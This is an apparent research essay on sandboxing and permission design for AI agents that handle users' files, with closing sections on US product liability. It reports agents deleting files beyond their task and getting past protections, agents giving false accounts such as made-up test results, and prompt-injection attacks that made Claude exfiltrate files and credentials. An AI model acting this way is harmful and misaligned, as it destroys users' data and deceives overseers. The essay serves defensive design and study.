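The case drew attention because of Yue's job. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who argued that if Meta's head of safety has such problems, everyone should ask how companies test these systems. The case is good evidence that expertise doesn't make an agent safe to use. But it isn't evidence of approval fatigue, because Yue noticed what was happening and tried to stop it.

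As in Replit's case, the only safeguard was an instruction. If software outside the model had blocked the deletions until Yue approved them, she would presumably have refused, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on instructions than against permission prompts. The agent replied afterwards that it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval in future. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a message in a long conversation, but the model can still fail to follow it. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access to her mailbox.

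## What containment stops and what it leaves open

Read-only access would have protected Yue's email. But a boundary only prevents harm that would have crossed it, so its value depends on where agents cause harm. Much of the evidence on that comes from users' public complaints.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's list of security flaws. The reports cover 13 agents, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. An AI agent did much of the sorting, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

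Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any harm. The damage figures come from the 207 reports in the first two groups, and each figure excludes reports that lacked the relevant detail.

Agents overwrote, emptied or otherwise wrongly changed files in 44 percent of these cases, deleted them in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. Cowork's no-delete setting would therefore have prevented little of the most common kind of damage. The loss was permanent in 40 percent of cases (total in 23 percent, partial in 17 percent). Recovery was easy in 31 percent and took considerable effort in the other 29 percent.

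In 68 percent of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11 percent it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. Most users (83 percent) noticed the damage immediately. That figure is probably too high, because people who never notice a loss don't report it.

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports:

| Source of the cause | Reports | Most common form |
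|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | An action that didn't match what the user wanted (130) |
| Software around the model | 218 | A safeguard that failed or that the agent could get around (147) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80) |

The counts add up to far more than 290 because one loss can have several causes. For example, a model may misread a request, a filter may fail to recognise the resulting command as a deletion, and the user may have turned off the prompts.

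Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports, so most of these losses happened without an attacker. Prompt injection may be more common than that, since a successful theft can leave no visible damage.

The software failures help explain why a limit has to cover everything the agent can do. In 77 reports, a rule applied to the agent's built-in file tools but not to its shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the file tool could print its contents from the command line. The researchers also count 130 reports of overly rigid rules as software failures. The total of 218 therefore includes rules that blocked ordinary work as well as rules that allowed too much, and doesn't mean that 218 protections broke down.

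### What a perfect folder boundary would have stopped

In 42 percent of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15 percent), the user's other files (14 percent) or secrets such as passwords and keys (13 percent). In one of these reports, the Codex app for Windows had full access to the computer and deleted more than 370 gigabytes of files outside the project.

Perfectly confining every agent to its project folder would have prevented the harm outside that folder, but not the harm in the other 58 percent of cases, in which the agent damaged files it was allowed to change. Davidov's lost photos are an example. He later advised against letting Cowork touch "anything that is hard to repair" (quoted in Landymore, *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*).

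Other reports describe similar losses. While reorganising a folder, Claude Code deleted, rather than archived, years of teaching materials that it couldn't categorise. In another case, iCloud had left empty placeholders on a computer for 110 legal documents. Cowork copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Copying files before deleting them is usually good protection, but only if something checks that the copy contains the files.

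The 42 percent figure counts cases, not damage. By the earlier formula, containment must remove more than 83 percent of the average damage to beat a reviewer with Anthropic's miss rate. A boundary that stops 42 percent of cases would do this if the average case outside the folder did about seven times as much damage as the average case inside. That is possible, because the outside cases include wiped drives and home folders, but nobody has measured it. A folder boundary seems a rather weak safeguard on its own, unless the agent works on a copy or the software can undo its changes.

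The 42 percent could also be too high or too low an estimate of what containment would prevent. Some tasks, such as installing a program, need files outside the project folder, so a user might have widened the boundary and let the same harm through. But an egress control could have stopped some leaks from inside the folder.

Public reports also aren't a random sample. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a damaged spreadsheet, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. The number of reports about each product partly reflects how many people use it, so the study can't show which agent is safest.

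Most of the reports also come from places where programmers complain. Permanent loss could be more common among nonexperts because they rarely use version control, although many have online storage that keeps old versions, as Baude did.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that makes an agent's changes reversible. (A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files.) It works as follows:

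1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and carries on working.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. If a command tries to open a file for which the rules require permission, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. The user can make the answer a lasting rule.
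4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The agent can't commit changes or approve its own requests.

The third step is necessary because nobody can undo a read. Once an agent has read a password, restoring the file that contained it doesn't make the password secret again.

The office worker would benefit mainly at the end, when he would see the names of the deleted files instead of having to judge the deletion command in advance. He could understand that list without knowing any code, and he could take his time because the originals would still be there.

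The questions about sensitive files suit him less well. In one of the researchers' examples, the user must decide whether the agent may read "id_rsa", a file that usually holds a private login key. A nonexpert is unlikely to know this, and a prompt naming a file he doesn't recognise is little better than one showing a command. YoloFS can also block a file outright, so a designer could block login keys and ask him only about familiar folders.

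YoloFS has other limits. It works only on Linux, which few office workers use, and it can't take back an email or a payment.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did something destructive. One command was supposed to format files but also deleted documentation. In some projects the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, while in others the harmful code was in a program whose source code was unavailable.

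Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in ten of the 11 projects. When it ran its commands through YoloFS, it detected the damage and restored an earlier snapshot in eight. The researchers hadn't told it to look for destructive changes. It identified them from the list of changed files, which showed, for example, that a program for checking code had deleted files when it had no reason to.

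In the other three projects, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude treated as a normal part of the process. The other two commands overwrote settings, and Claude judged the new settings reasonable. YoloFS still held all these changes back, so the original files survived.

The researchers say users could correct the problems in all three cases, but they didn't test whether users would. A user might well accept a change that the agent has just described as expected. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often missed errors in an agent's finished work, even when they knew about agents. YoloFS gives users another chance to catch the mistake but doesn't guarantee they will.

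In Codex, by contrast, each command ran into a sandbox restriction, and Codex then asked permission to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do, so a user who wanted the job done had good reason to approve it.

A separate test checked whether YoloFS gets in the way of routine work. It used 112 simple tasks, such as copying, deleting or searching for files:

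| Agent | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS showed no prompts for files inside the project and usually showed one for a file outside it. A program approved every prompt, so the table shows how often each product interrupts people, not how well people respond. The 99 percent success rate shows that holding changes back doesn't break basic file work, but each task was a single operation, so the rate is little evidence about a job that takes hours.

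### Three failures in Anthropic's products

Containment can also fail because the boundary takes effect too late or leaves a way around it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a project from someone else contained settings that made Claude Code run a script. Claude Code read the settings and ran the script while starting up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

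Anthropic's fix makes Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it loads a project's settings. Claude Code's sandbox would not have stopped the script, because it covers only shell commands. A container or virtual machine around the whole program would have limited the script to the files and addresses available inside. This is also better for nonexperts than the fix, which still leaves them to decide whether someone else's code is safe.

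The second failure was in Cowork. A malicious file in the user's connected folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them by sending other files from the folder to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork's egress filter let the files through because it checked only where data was going, and Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers.

An egress control that checked the account as well as the address would have stopped the attack. Anthropic has since added one that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's credentials. The same weakness could affect any approved service where strangers can open accounts, such as a file-sharing site. The folder boundary did limit the loss, since Claude could send only files the user had connected.

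Anthropic's phishing exercise required no technical flaw. The researcher tricked only one employee, and Anthropic then reran the prompt. The 24 thefts in 25 runs therefore measure how reliably Claude followed the prompt, not how easily employees fall for such emails. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

Blocking the outgoing transfer would have stopped the theft, and so would a file boundary that stopped Claude from reading the cloud credentials. By default, Claude Code's optional sandbox filters outgoing traffic but doesn't stop Claude from reading those credentials. Having both protections is safer because, as the Cowork case shows, stolen data can leave through an address the filter allows.

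The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They then added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

In its May account, Anthropic concluded that widely used components such as virtual machines had held, while its own additions had failed. That is a good reason to build as little of a boundary from scratch as possible. But standard components can fail too. According to a July report, Cowork could escape its virtual machine.

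### The cost in unfinished work

Tighter limits also stop agents from doing legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents first worked with administrator rights, open internet access and permission to change any file. They then repeated the tasks without administrator rights, and again under a strict policy that also limited them to 205 approved internet domains and a few writable folders.

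Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21 percent. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop, lowering the rate to 66.9 percent on its own. The file and network limits, together with some further restrictions on privileges, lowered it by only another 1.8 points. This is encouraging for products aimed at nonexperts, because tidying a folder or summarising a document rarely requires administrator rights.

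The drop in success also depended heavily on the task. Success barely changed on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strict policy, but it fell by 15.8 points on the other 32, for which the researchers had to write new solutions. Agents rarely gave up when they were blocked. They tried workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when they couldn't install it, which took time and money.

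The agents in this experiment had no advance information about the restrictions, so they might do better if the software provided it. The tasks were also technical, and the restrictions could hinder office work much less. Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how much harm the policy would prevent, so their results can't show whether its protection outweighed its drawbacks.

The agents' persistence is useful when they stay within the rules, but it can also lead them to try to get around containment. One of the 290 public reports describes Claude Code getting past three layers of protection to finish its task.

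### Users who do without protection

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38.2 percent) currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Prasakis recruited respondents mainly through his own professional and university networks and treats the survey as informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so ordinary users may be even less likely to have set up a sandbox.

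The 33 current and former users most often complained about getting network connections to work and having to set up their tools again, with eight mentioning each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. However, nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60 percent had never considered it, and 25.7 percent thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Making sandboxes easier to use would not reach most of these people unless the maker also turned them on by default.

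Default protection has to allow ordinary work, or people will turn it off. In 41 of the 290 public reports, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, or failed to protect files inside it. Some products respond to a blocked command by offering to run it without the sandbox, and repeated offers encourage users to disable the protection. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

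Designers can make containment more convenient, but often by giving up some protection. Prasakis built a sandbox, SideKernel, that automatically gives the agent access to the current folder. This saves the user a step, but Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can then read, change or destroy anything in that folder.

### What a boundary hides

Isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for security. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their endpoint security software, which monitors computers for suspicious activity, couldn't detect what the agent was doing. According to Anthropic, the software had no access to the virtual machine that contained Claude.

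Anthropic first let administrators export a record of events afterwards, which is useful for investigations but does not provide live monitoring. Its monitoring guide says the export includes prompts, responses, tool use and errors, and is available on Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a later test version that also provides transcripts of whole sessions, which the guide says require an Enterprise plan. These tools help companies with security staff, but home users have neither the tools nor the staff.

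Nonexperts also can't check whether a boundary works, so they have to rely on the engineers who set it up. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It said it believed proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access in the first three to a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. Neither side noticed the misunderstanding until Anthropic reviewed its records.

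## How containment should vary with the user's expertise

A limit that protects an office worker may only slow down a programmer who can judge the agent's commands himself. Anthropic therefore advises designers to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". It warns against too much friction for experts and too much trust in nonexperts.

Trusting a nonexpert too much means asking him to approve a deletion command he can't understand. Too much friction can also leave people unprotected. In Codex's default mode, mundane network calls and simple scripts often need the user's approval. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to Full Access, a mode in which the environment enforces no rules. Designers who want to spare experts some friction therefore need a boundary that experts will leave switched on.

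Anthropic's advice also assumes that experts are better at overseeing agents, and the evidence for this is mixed.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The figures on experienced users come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 percent. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

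Anthropic gives other explanations besides users switching from approving each step to stepping in when needed. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. People who dislike an agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

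Users who interrupt more often don't necessarily prevent more harm. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions probably stopped overreach, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. An interruption can also come too late. When Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000, assuming a steady pace.

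Anthropic cautions that its findings may not apply to other kinds of work, because people can test and compare software before releasing it. Supervision is also becoming harder for programmers. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10 percent of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

### Programming skill helps, but practice with agents may not

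Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separated programming skill from experience with agents. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and had an agent write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

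Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But if the pattern is right, someone who has used Claude Code for a thousand sessions may be comfortable with the agent but not much better at checking its work.

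Even the advanced group missed more than four in ten defects. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 cases, but often only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

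These participants were inspecting finished code, which is easier in one respect than approving a command, because they could run the code and look at the result. Inspecting the code was also their only task at the time.

### 303 people and a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 people online, of whom 39 percent worked in IT or another technical field and 89 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person did three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack:

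- In five tasks, the agent read a document or web page with hidden instructions. Invisible text in one CV inflated the candidate's qualifications, and a tampered questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high depression score.
- Three attacks exploited the agent's stored information or earlier conversation. The agent recommended a malicious software package, copied a user's heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking, or emailed personal details to the attacker and deleted the evidence.
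- In the remaining task, a false description of a taxi-booking tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare.

The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as having perceived the attack, and those who also correctly described how it worked counted as having identified it. For example, someone who only thought the taxi fare looked odd had perceived the attack but not identified it.

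The study's best-known results are that 8.6 percent perceived an attack and 2.7 percent identified one. Both come from the group that saw a single disclaimer at the start. Other groups had stronger warnings and noticed more:

| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
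| An alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Across all three groups, the rate was 14.1 percent. The interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, so a real product could show it only if its software had already detected the problem. Alerts helped most when checking was easy, raising the rate from 6.3 to 40 percent for cover letters but only from 9.3 to 15 percent for email.

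Technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants under every warning. In the task with the malicious package, none of them noticed the attack, compared with 8.1 percent of the others. In a task about evaluating code, 9.1 percent of them noticed, compared with 13.5 percent of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They think specialists judge the quality of the agent's output but trust the process that produced it.

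The paradox may not be real, because Li and colleagues report no significance test for these comparisons, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. They also aimed the coding tasks at people with coding experience, so some of the "other participants" may have been programmers too. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave people no visible protection against these attacks.

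The rates are also rough. Because every task contained an attack, nobody knows how many people would have reported something odd about an honest agent, and some of the 8.6 percent may have been reacting to something other than the attack. The low rates also partly reflect how well the attacks were hidden, since invisible text and deleted emails leave little to notice. The paper also gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

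### Knowledge, code and suspicion

An "expert" can be someone who knows the subject, can read an agent's commands, or is habitually suspicious. An accountant knows which spreadsheet the auditors need but may be unable to read a command that deletes it, while a programmer can read the command but may not know that the spreadsheet matters. When busy, either might approve the deletion without wondering why a request to tidy a folder involves deleting anything.

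Designers can use people's subject knowledge by letting them inspect results and choose which folders an agent can access. Users need to be able to read code only if a prompt shows them code. Suspicion would be useful everywhere, but products can't rely on users having it.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that people who are suspicious of AI notice attacks more often. Those who noticed an attack had rated their trust in AI at 3.68 out of five beforehand, compared with 3.96 for those who didn't. But when the researchers split participants into groups with high and low initial trust, the two groups noticed attacks equally often. Trust during the task was much more strongly associated with noticing attacks, and the detection rate was 23.2 percent among people with low trust and 7.0 percent among the rest. Participants gave that rating after the task, however, so noticing the attack may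 have lowered their trust.

Suspicion may come partly from bad experiences. In a survey of 73 agent users, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a kind of failure before considered it easier to notice. They also thought more severe failures were harder to notice. The survey did not test whether people actually noticed failures.

The effect of a bad experience may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, but users have little reason to stay suspicious of an agent that is right hundreds of times in a row.

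### How a product could recognise an expert

Suppose a designer still wants to give experts more freedom. The product then needs some way to tell who they are.

The simplest way to match containment to expertise is to go by the product's intended audience, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Code for developers. But developer tools now have many users who don't program. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June, about 20 percent of them knowledge workers rather than developers. A default suited to developers would be wrong for around a million people.

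That group was also growing more than three times as fast as the developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers with individual accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though a multiple that large suggests a small starting number. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), written by a reporter whose coding knowledge ended with early-2000s HTML, says "normal people" began letting Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code edit their files and run scripts at the start of the year.

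A product could instead ask users how expert they are, but the wording of the question matters a good deal. Li and colleagues asked people how confident they were in spotting problems with AI, and the answers had no relation to whether they noticed an attack. Dissanayake and colleagues asked a more concrete question, about skill in the programming language Python, and the answers predicted who fixed the defects. But their participants gained nothing by exaggerating. A user who expects experts to be interrupted less has a reason to claim expertise, and a scammer or an online tutorial can tell him which answer to give.

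In a company, an administrator can decide how much containment each user needs. The administrator may know who writes software for a living and can set limits that staff can't remove. This is probably the best available method, but job titles are a crude guide to expertise. A database engineer may know nothing about the payroll system his agent is using. Home users usually have no administrator except themselves, so they have to declare their own expertise. Codex has a similar weakness for people without technical knowledge, because it enforces file and network limits that "you control" (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*).

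The last option is to infer expertise from behaviour. Heavy use is a poor signal, because experience with agents didn't help people find defects. Frequent approval is worse, because Salerno and colleagues found that it can come from fatigue or a deadline. Even sophisticated code in someone's project is now weak evidence of expertise, since the agent may have written it. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of business staff's work with Codex was engineering or coding.

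Closer surveillance may not solve this. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' eye movements, heart rates, typing and cursor movements, but eye movements and heart rates did not reliably show who was catching the defects. People who fixed a defect spent longer on the task than those who didn't, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and typed for a smaller share of that time. But a pause in typing could mean either that the user is thinking or that they have stepped away.

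None of these methods is reliable enough to decide who should go without protection, so it is better to set the default for the least expert user the maker should expect and let others add exceptions. An office worker may lose a folder if the default is too loose, which is worse than the few minutes a programmer loses if it is too strict.

The exceptions should be narrow, such as access to one more folder or network address, instead of an "expert mode" that removes every limit. Then a false claim of expertise only slightly increases the damage an agent can do. The exceptions must also be easy to add, or programmers will go back to Full Access.

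### Two questions for each action

The procedure below is a synthesis. It combines Anthropic's advice about oversight with Salerno and colleagues' finding that people care whether they can reverse an action, and nobody has tested it as a whole. For each kind of action, a designer asks two questions:

1. Can the least expert foreseeable user predict the effect from what the product shows him?
2. Can the effect be undone?

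| | The effect can be undone | The effect can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can predict it** | Let the agent act, then show what it did. | Ask first, in plain language, and cap the possible damage. |
| **The user can't predict it** | Let the agent act in isolation, and keep the original until the user has seen the result. | Don't ask. Block the action, or redesign it until one of the answers changes. |

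Designers can answer the first question by showing the actual prompt to likely users and asking them what will happen if they click "allow". Someone who recognises the word "delete" but doesn't know which files will be deleted has not predicted the effect.

For the second question, an undo button counts only if an ordinary user would notice the problem in time and could restore everything without specialist help. A bin that empties after 30 days doesn't protect someone who looks at his family photos once a year. The agent must also have no access to the saved copy.

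Users who can predict an action's harmful effect may still approve it. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and still approved about 40 percent of the overreach. The procedure therefore adds a cap on damage to any approval of an irreversible action.

### Four actions

Nobody can undo reading a folder once the contents have left the computer, even though it looks like the safest of the four. Whether the user can predict the effect depends on the folder. He probably knows what is in "Tax returns", but may have forgotten the list of passwords he saved in "Documents" six years ago. The product should ask once, before work begins, and point out files that look financial or private. It should block access to login keys without asking. A programmer could have an exception for a technical folder he understands, although he can't reverse a leak either.

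When an agent is about to delete files, a prompt that shows the office worker a raw command fails both tests. Software that holds the changes and lists them at the end, as YoloFS does, does better on both and lets the agent work without interruption. Emptying the bin, which deletes the files permanently, is a separate action that needs his approval.

A programmer's agent can reasonably have more freedom to delete files in a project under version control, because the programmer can read the command and restore earlier versions. This exception should cover only files that version control has saved. Even so, 23.4 percent of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed would never let an agent delete files, and one interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion himself. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be rolled back, which would help both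 programmers and office workers.

A user who sees an email's recipient, full text and attachments can easily predict what sending it will do, but can't take it back. Permission prompts make the most sense for actions like this, and they needn't interrupt the user often. In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask permission for about 80 of every 10,000 actions. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions. Nearly half of them were software engineering, so an office agent that handles correspondence would probably ask more often.

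The software must show the user the actual message it is about to send, because a compromised agent could write a misleading summary. It must also cap the number of recipients. A user won't carefully read 200 messages but can check one template and a list of names. Programming skill makes little difference to this check. A sales assistant who knows that a discount is confidential is better placed to approve the email than the engineer who built the agent.

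An office worker can't predict what an unfamiliar script will do, and a programmer often can't either, because the script may call other programs whose code he hasn't seen. Where the script runs determines whether anyone can undo its effects. The agent should run it on a copy of the files, in a sandbox without passwords or network access. The user can then keep or discard the result.

Some scripts need access to the network or the real machine. If the user is a nonexpert, the product should refuse that access and offer another way to do the job. A programmer could approve access to one named address or folder after reading the script, but should still keep passwords where the script can't read them, because none of the technical professionals in Li and colleagues' study noticed the malicious package.

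Coding expertise matters a good deal for only two of the four actions, deletion and running scripts, and even there it mainly justifies exceptions to the boundary. For reading and email, it matters more that the user knows what the files and messages contain.

Judging actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A user might sensibly let an agent read his medical records and, separately, let it fetch web pages, without realising that it could put the records into a web address and send them to a stranger. So once an agent has read private files, the software should restrict where it can send data for the rest of the session, whoever the user is.

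## Who answers for foreseeable misuse

If a maker ignores this advice and an office worker loses his files after approving a command he can't understand, either he or the maker that asked for his approval bears the loss. In the United States, who bears it depends mainly on product liability, the state law on harm from defective products.

A product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, a bad design or an inadequate warning. The office worker could complain about the warning, since the prompt never told him in plain words what he would lose. But he has a stronger complaint about the design, which let one uninformed click permanently destroy files.

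Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a nonbinding summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, academics and lawyers. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe".

Under Comment l, an official note to that section, a maker must adopt a safer design where one is reasonable and may not rely instead on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum of such risks". The comment explains that a warning may not reach users, who may also be inattentive or have too little reason to heed it. A permission prompt that shows a raw command can fail in all three ways. The user sees the command without understanding it, it may be his fortieth prompt that day, and he wants the job finished.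 However, the comment says that adequate warnings are normally enough when no safer design is reasonable.

### A tyre with a warning label

Roberto Martinez, a Texas mechanic, was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) describes a prominent label on the tyre, with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air and a warning never to put the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it while inflating it. Martinez did both. He assumed that the rim was 16 inches because a 16-inch tyre had just come off it.

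He claimed that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, but not that the warning was inadequate. Goodrich's bead was made of several thin wires and tended to break at the splice. Competitors had begun switching to a single thicker wire in 1977. Goodrich's own expert testified that on the wrong rim the old bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the single-wire bead would hold until at least 130.

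Goodrich replied that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. At the hearing, transcribed in the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), its lawyer called the accident an obvious misuse. The court ruled for Martinez five to four and refused to follow comment j of the previous Restatement, which let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. Under the newer approach, the jury weighs a warning as one factor, not as "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A Goodrich engineer had conceded at trial that people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

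A warning can even hurt the maker's case, because it shows that the maker expected the misuse. Goodrich's predecessor companies knew about mismatched tyres by 1972, and one of them had tested the explosion by 1976. Agent makers have left similar evidence. Anthropic's safety guide warns users about prompt injection, and the company has published how rarely people refuse an approval prompt. It would struggle to convince a jury that it had not foreseen careless approval.

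The four dissenting judges agreed with comment l but thought the majority had misread it. In their view, a maker has to redesign a product only if a large enough risk remains after the warning. Goodrich had sold thousands of tyres with warning labels, and the record showed only one other claim of injury involving such a label. The stronger bead would have made an explosion less likely but not impossible, since a mechanic could keep pumping. The dissenters gave the example of an aerosol can, which isn't defective merely because someone could design one that doesn't explode in a fire. They also thought it unfair that careful customers should pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

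To use the dissent's argument, an agent maker would have to show that losses are rare. Public reports of damaged files can't show how often losses occur, but a lawsuit might bring out the companies' own figures. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) regards such disclosure as a main benefit of product liability, which pushes makers to find out about their products' risks and reveal them.

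According to Sharkey, few states have adopted the Restatement's requirement that the plaintiff identify a reasonable alternative design, though most courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. California's supreme court explained in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), reprinted in H2O's open casebook *Products Liability*, that a plaintiff can prove a design defective by showing either that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The consumer-expectation test isn't available when people can't judge from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. It may suit the office worker fairly well, however, because people need no technical knowledge to expect that tidying a folder won't destroy its contents.

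### When the user bears the loss

A maker would have several defences. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026), a plaintiff recovers nothing if he misused the product in a way the maker couldn't foresee and the misuse caused the injury. This defence fits poorly when a user clicks "allow" without reading, because that misuse is highly foreseeable. It fits better if a user rewrites the software to remove its confinement, which might also count as a material alteration, another defence in the guide. Turning off a sandbox with a switch the maker provided seems to be neither unforeseeable misuse nor a material alteration.

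There is also no duty to warn of an obvious danger. In one California case, a child shot someone in the eye with a slingshot, and the court held that the sellers didn't have to warn that slingshots are dangerous. In Texas, however, a design can be defective even when the danger is obvious. The defence also depends on which danger has to be obvious. Everyone knows that deleting files loses them, but the office worker couldn't see that this command would delete his.

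Comparative fault is a more serious problem for the user. It divides responsibility among those who contributed to an injury, and § 17 of the American Law Institute's *Third Restatement* covers its use between a plaintiff and the sellers of a defective product. If the lost files were worth $10,000 and a jury put 30 percent of the blame on the user, he would typically recover $7,000.

The driver in *Soule*, who was apparently not wearing a seat belt, broke both ankles when her car's floor crumpled in a collision. The jury found that she was partly at fault but that her fault hadn't caused the ankle injuries, and it awarded her $1.65 million. A user with no backup is in a similar but worse position, because the missing backup is plainly part of why his loss is permanent.

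The jury didn't blame Martinez at all, although he had changed about a thousand tyres and admitted he knew he shouldn't lean over one. He had a sensible reason to think the rim was the right size. There was evidence that the shop's tyre-mounting machine was broken and that everyone there inflated tyres the same way. An office worker could offer a similar defence if he and all his colleagues click "allow" because the work would otherwise stop.

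### What a maker may assume about experts

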